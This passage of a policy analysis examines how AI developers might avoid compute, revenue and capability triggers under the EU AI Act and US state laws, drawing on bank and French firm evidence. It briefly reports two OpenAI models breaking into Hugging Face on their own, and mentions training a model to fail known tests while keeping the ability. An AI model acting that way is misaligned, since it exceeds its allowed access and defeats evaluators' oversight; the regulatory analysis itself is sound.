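AI developers also approach a fixed threshold much faster than banks do. A bank with $9.5 billion in assets that grows by 4% a year reaches $10 billion in about 16 months. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI uses in its projections, a developer's compute would grow by the same percentage in 12 days. In practice, compute rises in jumps from one model to the next. If each run is 4.6 times as large as the last, a run that crosses a threshold has about a one-in-six chance of landing within 30% above it. Most developers will jump over the range where stopping might be worthwhile, much as banks do when they cross by merger.

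Researchers who look for bunching among AI developers have few cases to study, a problem that also weakened Kay and colleagues' study of banks. The shortage should ease at a fixed compute threshold, since Epoch AI's median projection is that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. But only about 11 models that year are projected to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, so capability thresholds that concern only the most advanced models will still apply to a handful of companies.

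Under-reporting is riskier for an AI developer than it was for a French employer. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine for a developer with turnover below €500 million is €15 million. If such a developer saved €1 million by under-reporting its compute, and the office always imposed the maximum fine when it detected this, the expected fine would exceed the saving at a 7% chance of detection. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

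The chance of detection may be lower than 7%. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect. That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

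The evidence from French firms and banks does not show what happens when a company writes its own threshold. The only evidence on how often AI developers change their thresholds, and why, comes from their own short record.

### What would stopping cost a developer?

Suppose that a model's value to its developer rises with the square root of training compute. This is the assumption behind the simple formula for French firms, with compute in place of workers. If a run at the threshold costs K, and the developer would prefer x times as much compute, stopping at the threshold costs it:

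K(√x − 1)²

In a hypothetical case where K is $50 million and x is 2, the preferred run costs $100 million and produces a model worth $200 million, for a profit of $100 million. The run at the threshold costs $50 million and produces a model worth $141.4 million, for a profit of $91.4 million. Stopping at the threshold therefore costs the developer $8.6 million in profit.

| Compute the developer wants, relative to the threshold | Loss if K is $50 million | Loss if K is $10 million | Loss if K is $225 million | Loss if K is $50 million and value rises with compute^0.8 |
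|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| 2 times | $8.6 million | $1.7 million | $39 million | $3.2 million |
| 10 times | $234 million | $47 million | $1.05 billion | $76 million |

A developer that wants 20% more compute than the threshold loses less than 1% of the cost of a run at the threshold by stopping there, while one that wants ten times the threshold loses more than four times that cost.

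The right value of K is uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP into chip-hours and multiplies by a rental price. Its ranges for rental price and chip utilization imply that a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million, with a central estimate of about $22 million. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 costs ten times as much, or about $225 million. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, or only about $10 million per 10^25 FLOP. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated €234 million for a 10^25 model because it included the full purchase price of the chips and servers, plus a year's salaries. The $50 million figure is towards the top of the range for rented chips and leaves some room for staff costs.

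The assumption that a model's value grows with the square root of its training compute is also a guess. It implies that ten times the compute makes a model about 3.2 times as valuable. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks, most of them with one of 13 AI models. Ten times the training compute cut the time per task by only about 6%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. If customers paid only for time saved, a model's value would rise much more slowly with compute than the square root implies.

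But the tasks took less than an hour, and participants used a plain chat window without the tools that current models have. A developer with a slightly better model may also take customers from its rivals, which an experiment on individual workers can't measure. Slower returns would lead developers to want smaller runs. But if a developer still wanted twice the threshold, its loss from stopping at the threshold would rise from $8.6 million towards a limit of about $19 million, because the compute it gave up would be worth more than the last unit it had planned to buy.

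### What do the duties cost?

The Future Society's estimate is the most useful for this comparison because it varies with training compute. The organisation estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the AI Act that it considered the strictest under negotiation. For a model at 10^25 FLOP, it assumed five extra staff for four months, an outside evaluation costing about €138,000, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, for a total of just under €1 million.

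The Future Society, which was arguing for stronger rules, called this estimate an upper bound. But the EU's code of practice now also asks companies to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. A developer that can't do so must improve its safeguards or wait, and the estimate doesn't include the cost of either.

Cost estimates for a simpler duty differ by a factor of more than 20. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At about $100 an hour, a typical rate for a lawyer in California's official cost estimates, each company would spend about $33,000 a year. Industry groups objected that the department's estimate was too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to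 $815,500 a year.

Rinehart (2025) describes both figures in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* but doesn't trust either kind of estimate very far. Officials often rely on personal judgement, and a 2018 federal review of 200 paperwork estimates found one that was too low by as much as $270 million. Companies tend to overestimate costs, as banks did with Dodd–Frank.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on avoidance under the AI Act, cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. The €400,000 is less than half of The Future Society's total, but 17% is a far larger share than the 0.42% of investment The Future Society calculated for a 10^25 model. The 17% figure probably fits small projects better than large training runs, because much of the paperwork costs the same whatever the model's size.

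The next table shows which developers each cost would keep below the threshold, using the square-root formula with K at $50 million and counting one euro as one dollar.

| Cost that begins at the threshold | Amount | Largest run held back, relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting proposal, official hours | $33,000 | 1.05 times |
| US reporting proposal, highest industry figure | $815,500 | 1.27 times |
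| The Future Society's estimate | $1 million | 1.3 times |
| The same, plus a four-month delay for a small developer | $4.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 17% of the cost of the whole run | Grows with the run | 2.6 times |

The delay figure in the fourth row is for a hypothetical developer with $100 million in yearly revenue, whose new model would raise revenue by 10%. Releasing the model four months late would cost the developer about $3.3 million. The true loss might be smaller, because testing can overlap with training and the four months in The Future Society's estimate are staff time, not calendar time.

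Delay costs a leading company far more than paperwork. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at $81 billion. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each week of delay costs about $156 million in revenue. The loss in profit would be smaller, since some customers would buy a week later and revenue is not profit, but even a tenth of that sum is many times the cost of the paperwork.

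### Leading developers

Leading developers are unlikely to bunch below compute triggers. Grok 4's training compute was about 50 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that wanted that much compute would lose $1.8 billion by stopping at the threshold if K is $50 million, and about $370 million if K is $10 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a duty that costs €1 million would be about 0.01% of that.

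California's duties add even less for these companies. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says that developers comply with the transparency duty if they already publish the required information with their models. The prediction that leading developers will not hold their flagship models just below a trigger deserves high confidence because it holds under any plausible change in the assumptions. It would be wrong if a leading developer with enough chips for a larger run trained several flagship models in a row to just below a trigger.

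Capability triggers are different, because crossing one can restrict what the company sells. The likely response depends on how much customers value the dangerous ability. Few customers pay for detailed knowledge of pathogens, so a company could leave some of it out of the training data with little loss of revenue. Real restraint is therefore plausible for pathogen knowledge, but much less plausible for coding, cyber skills and AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company in that position is unlikely to hold back the ability that its automated research threshold measures.

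For those valuable abilities, companies are more likely to delay for weeks, interpret uncertain tests generously, and reword the threshold. A company could also keep a model for internal use while it prepares its safeguards. In Europe, it may still have duties under the AI Act, which can cover a model that has not been publicly released (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

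We can be only moderately confident that the evidence carries over to AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both declared thresholds crossed before they had proof, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies simply tried to avoid crossing them. But in those cases the companies could still release their products, at least in restricted form. The prediction is therefore that companies will declare a threshold crossed later when doing so would block a major release. A company could refute this by declaring such a threshold crossed on uncertain evidence and then withholding a valuable model for many months. It would also count against the prediction if outsiders with full access repeated the tests and found no tendency for companies to underrate models close to a threshold.

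### Followers near a compute or revenue limit

Companies some way behind the leaders have more reason to care about a duty that costs €1 million. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and Denain and Wu estimate that about 23% of this, or $32 million, went into the final training runs of the models it released. A single run at 10^25 FLOP would cost $22 million, which is most of that $32 million.

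If such a company wanted to use 1.2 times the threshold amount of training compute, it would gain by staying below the threshold. But it could do so in ways that sacrifice less than training a weaker model would. Most research compute goes into experiments and other work outside the final training run, and the EU does not count experiments that only teach engineers something. A follower could therefore use more of its compute to find efficient methods and less for the final run. It could also train on the outputs of a leader's model, whose own training compute would not count. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

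Followers near the 10^25 FLOP threshold are therefore likely to respond mostly by restructuring. Some may use the 30% margin of error in the EU's guidelines to report a total below the threshold, and others may delay a larger run until the Commission decides whether to raise it. Few are likely to train with less compute than they wanted, and only if they wanted slightly more than the threshold allows.

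Confidence in this prediction can be moderate at best, and low for the size of the effect. Distillation and better methods save money with or without a trigger, so their spread alone wouldn't show that developers are responding to one. A growing cluster of distilled models just below 10^25 FLOP after enforcement began would be stronger evidence. The prediction would fail if the AI Office's records showed the number of models changing smoothly across the threshold.

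The $500 million revenue limit in California and New York should produce even less bunching. It applies only to developers that have also used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a training run of that size costs around $100 million. Few companies with revenue below the limit will spend that much on one run unless investors pay for it.

If the extra duties cost $1 million a year and the company keeps half of each additional dollar of revenue as profit, giving up more than $2 million in sales, or 0.4% of the limit, would cost it more than it saved. But moving a contract from December to January costs almost nothing and could put off the duties for a year, because they depend on revenue in the previous calendar year. The prediction is therefore at most an occasional one-year delay. It would be refuted if several developers held their revenue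 between $450 million and $500 million for years.

### Open-weight developers

Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and modify it. They have the same reasons to stay below a compute trigger as other companies of their size, but they may also have an exemption to lose. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk, so a model that crosses 10^25 operations can lose the exemption.

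A capability trigger could affect open-weight developers much more. If a closed model can do something dangerous, its developer can still argue that filters and account checks keep the risk acceptable. An open-weight developer can't make that argument, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. To meet the same safety standard, it would have to keep the model closed, offer a weaker version or not release it at all. Any of these would be a very large notch for a company whose customers chose it because its models are open.

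Three responses are likely among open-weight developers subject to such a trigger. They may remove dangerous material from the training data, which would be real restraint if others could not easily restore the ability. They may keep their strongest model closed and publish a smaller one. Or they may exclude European users through the licence. They may also be tempted to test weakly, but this is riskier for them than for developers of closed models because outsiders can test the published weights themselves, although others will have copies by the time those tests find the ability.

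Confidence in this prediction should be low, because the French and bank evidence doesn't cover products that, like open-weight models, can't be withdrawn after release, and many open-weight developers have no capability threshold to respond to. The prediction would be wrong if developers that had committed to a threshold kept publishing models that independent testers placed above it. It would also be wrong if a few hours of further training usually restored the abilities developers had removed, because removing them would then be closer to restructuring than to restraint.

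### When stopping short is what the rule intends

In their Liberty Street Economics article, Morgan and Yang ask whether bunching, which economists usually treat as harmful, might sometimes be beneficial. A larger bank can do more damage when it fails, so a rule that discourages growth may reduce the danger, and may do so more efficiently than blunter methods. They cite Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, who suggested making it a goal of regulation to "lean against bank size" and then looking for the best tool. They add that nobody considers a $10 billion bank a danger to the whole financial system, so they apply the argument only to higher thresholds.

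The same argument is stronger for some AI triggers. If a developer leaves out the knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and skilled testers confirm that the model can't supply it, the trigger has prevented the harm without relying on a filter. The developer also avoids having to write a long safety argument, but the public loses little because the model is less dangerous, so regulators should welcome this kind of bunching.

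The argument is much weaker for compute. When Merali had experts grade the models' unaided work on a seven-point scale, ten times the training compute raised the grade by about half a point. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^25 would score about 0.04 points lower, and users would need about half a percent more time per task. A developer that stops just below a compute trigger therefore gives up almost no ability, useful or dangerous, but avoids all the duties that begin there. If those duties would have reduced the model's risk by a tenth, the public is worse off unless the smaller training run reduces the risk by at least a tenth.

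A bank that stays at $9.9 billion in assets remains about the same size, but an AI developer that stays below a compute limit can still build more capable models as methods improve. Merali attributes about 44% of the yearly time savings to better methods, though this split is as uncertain as the estimate for compute.

Restraint by one company may also shift the danger instead of reducing it. Total risk could rise if customers move to a rival whose model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it ended its commitment to pause, and Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The argument is convenient for a company that does not want to pause. It is also weaker for the most dangerous abilities when only one company has them, because that company's restraint delays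 when anyone could misuse them.

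## Which trigger designs leave less room for avoidance?

Having someone other than the developer measure what a model can do would be the most useful change, because developers are more likely to avoid a trigger by testing and counting in their own favor than by training weaker models. No design stops every kind of avoidance, and most create a new threshold or category for developers to target.

| Design | Avoidance it makes harder | What developers can still do |
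|---|---|---|
| Outside measurement | Under-reporting | Prepare the model for known tests |
| Repeated measurement | Timing an activity around one date | Delay growth all year |
| Adding up affiliates and related models | Splitting and distillation | Work through independent partners |
| Designation by a regulator | Redesign around a fixed number | Lobby, go to court, withhold information |
| Warning level | Stopping just below the trigger unseen | Stop below the warning level |
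| Duty to show absence | Weak testing | Dispute what counts as proof |
| Smaller steps in duty | Stopping far short of the preferred size | Stop slightly short of each step |
| Trigger based on the developer | Keeping each model small | Relabel or outsource research |

### Measurement by outsiders

Outside measurement mainly addresses under-reporting. In France, the spike at 49 employees appeared on the forms that employers filled in, but not in payroll records. Outside measurement does much less about firms that actually stay small to avoid a threshold. Examiners check US banks' balance sheets, and banks still bunch below $10 billion by growing more slowly.

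For a compute trigger, the chip owner's logs would be the closest equivalent to payroll records. A capability trigger needs outside testers with time, good tools and a version of the model without its safeguards. The EU has the legal powers for this. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that the Commission can now demand documents and run its own evaluations, and that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. The AI Office has asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The Office has 36 staff in its evaluation unit, so it would probably have to leave much of the testing to others.

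Martino Lena argues that access is not enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling developers how to make them. A public record of the choices would also make penalties easier to apply, because officials can rarely prove that a judgement about a model's ability was dishonest, but they can prove that a developer claimed to have given the model ten attempts at each task when it gave one.

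Each outside evaluator with full access is another person who could leak a dangerous model. An evaluator whom the developer picks and pays also has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator could assign the evaluator and set the fee instead.

### Repeated measurement

Daily averages, which the Basel Committee prefers, would remove most of what the largest banks gain by shrinking for a few days at year-end.

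Averaging works less well for AI developers because they grow so fast. A company with revenue of $100 million, $300 million and $900 million in successive years has a three-year average of $433 million, below the $500 million limit in California and New York. It would be better to add up the previous 12 months of revenue every quarter. Moving a contract from December to January would then postpone the duties by three months instead of a year. But repeated measurement can also give owners a new way to avoid a rule. Under France's five-year rule, for example, one year below 50 employees restarts the count.

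Training compute is a running total, so it doesn't need to be averaged across dates. Regulators should repeat capability tests after release, as tools improve, and use the highest credible result, since an attacker needs only one method that works. But the highest of many results may be due to luck. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so regulators should confirm a high score with a second test.

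### Related companies and models

A rule that counts affiliates together stops a company from avoiding a threshold simply by splitting itself up. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that US labour, bankruptcy and banking law already has tests for treating connected companies as one. They expect such tests to work unusually well in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. There is some support for this from France, where courts can count connected companies together and Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sign that firms near 50 employees were splitting up.

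Avoidance through independent partners is harder to prevent. Small US banks issue cards for financial technology companies and still collect uncapped fees. Similarly, an AI company could license a model from a laboratory it does not control.

Triggers that assess each model separately can miss risks from related models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a powerful agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weaker model that knows about them. Each might pass a capability test alone, but the two could be dangerous together, so testers should examine the combinations that a developer's systems allow. For compute triggers, regulators could add the compute used for a teacher model to that of a student distilled from it, but this would also catch many weak students of large teachers. It is also unclear how far to extend the rules to related models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether they should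 cover a small model if a larger, already regulated model discovered its architecture.

### Designation by a regulator

A regulator that can designate individual models can reach a developer that got under a threshold without making its model less dangerous. The European Commission's *Recital 111* presents this power as a complement to the compute threshold. The criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII* and on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. It could therefore designate a distilled model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, even though that is too little compute to trigger the presumption.

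A trigger with several criteria can still be avoided if firms know the formula. The capital surcharge for the largest banks depends on more than a dozen indicators, and the banks reduce several of them at year-end. Discretion leaves less room for avoidance because it gives developers no fixed number to stay below. Annex XIII does set one fixed number, since a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A developer could try to stay below that figure by selling through resellers, but it would gain little because market impact is only one part of the assessment.

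Officials elsewhere have used discretion with mixed results. The US Commerce Department moved quickly against Nvidia's H20 chip, though at great cost to the company, while the European Commission has been slow to decide whether to designate ChatGPT and Telegram under the Digital Services Act. A regulator that lacks staff and information can do little with a power to designate.

It also makes the law less predictable. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from an advocacy group, asserts that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A company in that position cannot plan, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rivals equally. The EU has published criteria and allows reassessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer with new reasons can request a reassessment, but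 it must wait at least six months after the decision, a large part of an AI model's commercial life.

### Warning levels

A warning level is a point below the main trigger that carries a light duty, such as a notice or an outside test. The EU's notice rule is similar, because a developer has two weeks to notify after learning that a model *will* meet the threshold. But a developer that plans to stop just below that, at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, never has to send the notice. If notices were required from 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the AI Office would learn about models just below the trigger, where bunching would appear.

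Direct evidence from other fields is scarce, but the notch model suggests that a light duty would cause little avoidance of its own. Suppose a notice costs $33,000, the official estimate for the US reporting proposal, and a run at the warning level costs $25 million. If a model's value rises with the square root of its compute, the notice would lead developers to stay below the warning level only if they would otherwise have exceeded it by about 7% or less.

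A warning level for capability that requires an outside test could also encourage avoidance. If crossing the main trigger would cost a company $10 million, and the test has a 50% chance of placing its model above that trigger, then reaching the warning level has an expected cost of $5 million. That would give the company good reason to stay below the warning level too. Randomly testing models that score below the warning level would reduce the benefit of staying there.

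### A duty to show that the capability is absent

Under an ordinary capability trigger, a developer that tests badly may fail to find the capability and so avoid the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to such triggers partly because they discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. A rule that applies the duties unless the developer shows that the capability is absent reverses this incentive, because a developer whose tests are weak remains subject to the duties.

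Anthropic's earlier policy worked roughly this way and led the company to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections before it knew the model needed them. The EU also puts the burden of proof on a developer that contests the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission must reject an argument that lacks enough support.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability takes many attempts. If a model fails at a dangerous task in 60 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a person who could try 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the upper bound to 0.5% would take about 600 failed attempts.

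Requiring capability tests of every small developer would be wasteful, so the rule needs a first filter, such as a compute or spending threshold, and developers can bunch below it. They could also train a model to fail the known tests while keeping the underlying ability. Evaluators can respond by using secret tests and by training the model further to try to restore the ability.

### Smaller steps in duty

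When each threshold adds only a small increase in duties, firms have less reason to stay below it, whether by actually holding back, under-reporting or restructuring. Banks cluster less below $250 billion in assets, where most duties only become stricter, than below $100 billion, where new kinds of duty begin. According to Banking Exchange's *Fed's Bowman recommits to regulating banks by size*, Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, criticised an earlier capital proposal, saying it would make requirements largely the same for all banks above $100 billion and create a "severe cliff effect" at that threshold.

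The notch model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Take a duty that costs $4 million and begins where a training run costs $50 million. It holds back developers that want up to 1.65 times the threshold. Now divide it into four duties of $1 million each, beginning at one, two, four and eight times the threshold:

| Where the step begins | Cost of a run at that point | Largest run held back, relative to the step |
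|---|---|---|
| The threshold | $50 million | 1.30 times |
| 2 times | $100 million | 1.21 times |
| 4 times | $200 million | 1.15 times |
| 8 times | $400 million | 1.10 times |

A developer that wants to reach 1.5 times the threshold would no longer stop at it. But it would face only a quarter of the duties, so the public would lose some protection unless the first step began lower. More steps would also create more boundaries to dispute.

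Some duties are hard to impose in part. Protecting a model against half of the likely methods of theft does not halve the risk, because a thief will use one of the others. Access to a model is easier to grant in stages, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, and staging access costs a company less than withholding the whole product.

### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties mainly to companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

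One objection to compute triggers is that training compute has become a worse guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly too small for the compute threshold in California's vetoed 2024 bill. A trigger based on a company's spending would cover its small models as well as its large ones, along with risks that no single model creates, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm. Regulators would not need to define a "new" model, because the company could report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or uses.

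Banks also bunch below company-level thresholds, but staying below a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending would cost a large AI company more. Anthropic, for example, spends billions of dollars every quarter and could not plausibly shrink that much. If the value of research rises with the square root of spending, a duty costing $5 million a year would hold back only companies that would otherwise spend between $1 billion and about $1.15 billion a year. There may be none in a given year, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US companies at the frontier.

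A company could avoid the trigger more easily through accounting, by classifying research as product development, buying it from an independent laboratory or postponing spending until January. The words "plans to spend" partly block postponement, though officials would have to prove what the company intended.

A more serious weakness is that the trigger misses capable models from smaller companies. MiniMax's yearly spending on research compute is only about a seventh of the sample threshold, and a company of that size can learn from a leader's model through distillation. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities could spread well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. A spending trigger therefore works better alongside model-based rules than in place of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrids, such as a law that covers all the risky activities of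 any company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP. California's law is a partial example, since it combines compute with revenue.

### The case for a bright line

A fixed numerical threshold is easy to apply, and developers can know before training whether they will cross it. A fixed threshold also limits officials' power to favour one company over another.

W. Blake Marsh (2025), an economist at the Kansas City Fed, argues that precise definitions can separate risky banks from safe ones of the same size, but that they may require new data and banks may not understand or agree with their classification. Precise definitions may also make little difference to which banks qualify. Marsh compared two definitions of a community bank, one a limit of $10 billion in assets and the other based on size, location, concentration and business model. The two counts differed by about 2,000 banks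 in the 1980s, but recently by only 204.

That comparison is less reassuring for AI. The complex definition includes size, so the two definitions agree partly by construction, and nearly all community banks are far too small for the choice between them to matter. The comparison also doesn't show how banks near $10 billion behave. In AI, computation predicts ability less reliably than size predicts business model among small banks.

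A bright-line threshold is best used to decide who must report and submit to testing, where certainty matters most and the duties are light. Regulators can then use designation and outside tests to cover models that the threshold misses. The EU's system already works roughly this way, though developers still do most of the testing.

### Should thresholds rise over time?

US banks want higher thresholds, and in 2026 the Fed largely agreed. In June two industry groups asked the Fed to adjust its large-bank thresholds for growth and inflation since 2019 and to index them automatically afterward (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds*, 2026). Senator Katie Britt planned an indexing bill (Williams, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Bowman supports the five-year adjustments the Fed is considering, arguing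 that a fixed dollar threshold becomes more burdensome as prices rise and the economy grows, even for a bank whose relative size and risk have not changed.

How much indexing raises a threshold depends on the index. Bowman has suggested nominal GDP, which includes inflation and real growth, according to American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks*. Banking Dive cites an analyst's estimate that using it would raise the large-bank thresholds by roughly 40–50%, about as much as the changes the Fed has been discussing.

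A threshold can defeat its purpose if it is never updated. US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1970, and Zywicki calculates that the inflation-adjusted equivalent today would exceed $80,000. The resulting mass of routine reports may make suspicious ones harder to find.

But raising a threshold also benefits identifiable firms, which have reason to lobby for it. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, names Deutsche Bank's US arm and American Express among the biggest beneficiaries. Banks that expect an increase also have reason to stay below the threshold until it happens. An analyst cited by Banking Dive thinks US Bancorp has been selling assets to delay reaching $700 billion. If the economy grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, an adjustment every five years raises the threshold by 28% at once, so a bank that reaches it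 in the fourth year only has to hold back briefly. Smaller yearly adjustments would weaken that incentive.

Whether an AI compute trigger should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A trigger meant to cover models with a particular dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve, because developers need less computation to reach that ability. A trigger meant to cover only the leading models should rise with the largest training runs. If algorithms double in efficiency every nine months, three years of progress would justify lowering a 10^25 FLOP trigger to about 6 × 10^23. If the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, the same period would justify raising it to almost 10^27, more than 1,500 times the lowered figure.

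The AI Act does not make clear which of these aims its threshold serves. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, amendments should keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve. Developers will probably argue for a higher threshold. The Commission should decide which aim the threshold serves before agreeing to raise it.

### A model just under the trigger

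A hypothetical test has 100 tasks that represent steps in making a biological weapon. The trigger is 50 correct answers, and a new model gets 47.

Under a simple company-run trigger, the developer tests the model once on 100 tasks, records 47 successes and releases the model with a short summary. This result is weak evidence that the model belongs below the threshold. Chance alone gives a margin of about 10 points either way, so the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The developer also chose how many attempts to allow, and a developer that deliberately tested badly could publish the same summary as an honest one.

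The second design adds outside measurement, a warning level at 35 and a duty to show that the capability is absent, so the full duties apply unless the whole margin of error lies below 50. A score of 47 is above the warning level, so the regulator assigns an evaluator, who uses unseen tasks, better tools and several attempts per task. The full duties apply if the evaluator records 60, and also if the evaluator records 47, because the margin of error then reaches 57.

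The developer then has two ways to escape the duties. It could pay for a much larger test of about 1,100 tasks, which would narrow the margin of error to three points, or it could retrain the model without the dangerous material. If the score fell to 20, the range would be 12 to 28, entirely below the warning level. The second design therefore rewards a large reduction in the dangerous ability, whereas under the first a four-point drop benefits the developer as much as a forty-point drop.

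The drawbacks are delay and extra duties for some models that really are below the trigger. If outside testing took four weeks, the small developer in the earlier example, with $100 million in revenue and a model that would add 10% to that, would lose about $770,000 in sales. A company with Anthropic's revenue could lose more than $600 million. Starting the outside tests during training would shorten the wait, as would allowing a limited release to verified customers in the meantime. The remaining drawbacks are probably acceptable for biological weapons, since few customers want that knowledge. They are harder to justify for coding or AI research, where the ability that worries the regulator is also the one customers are paying for.
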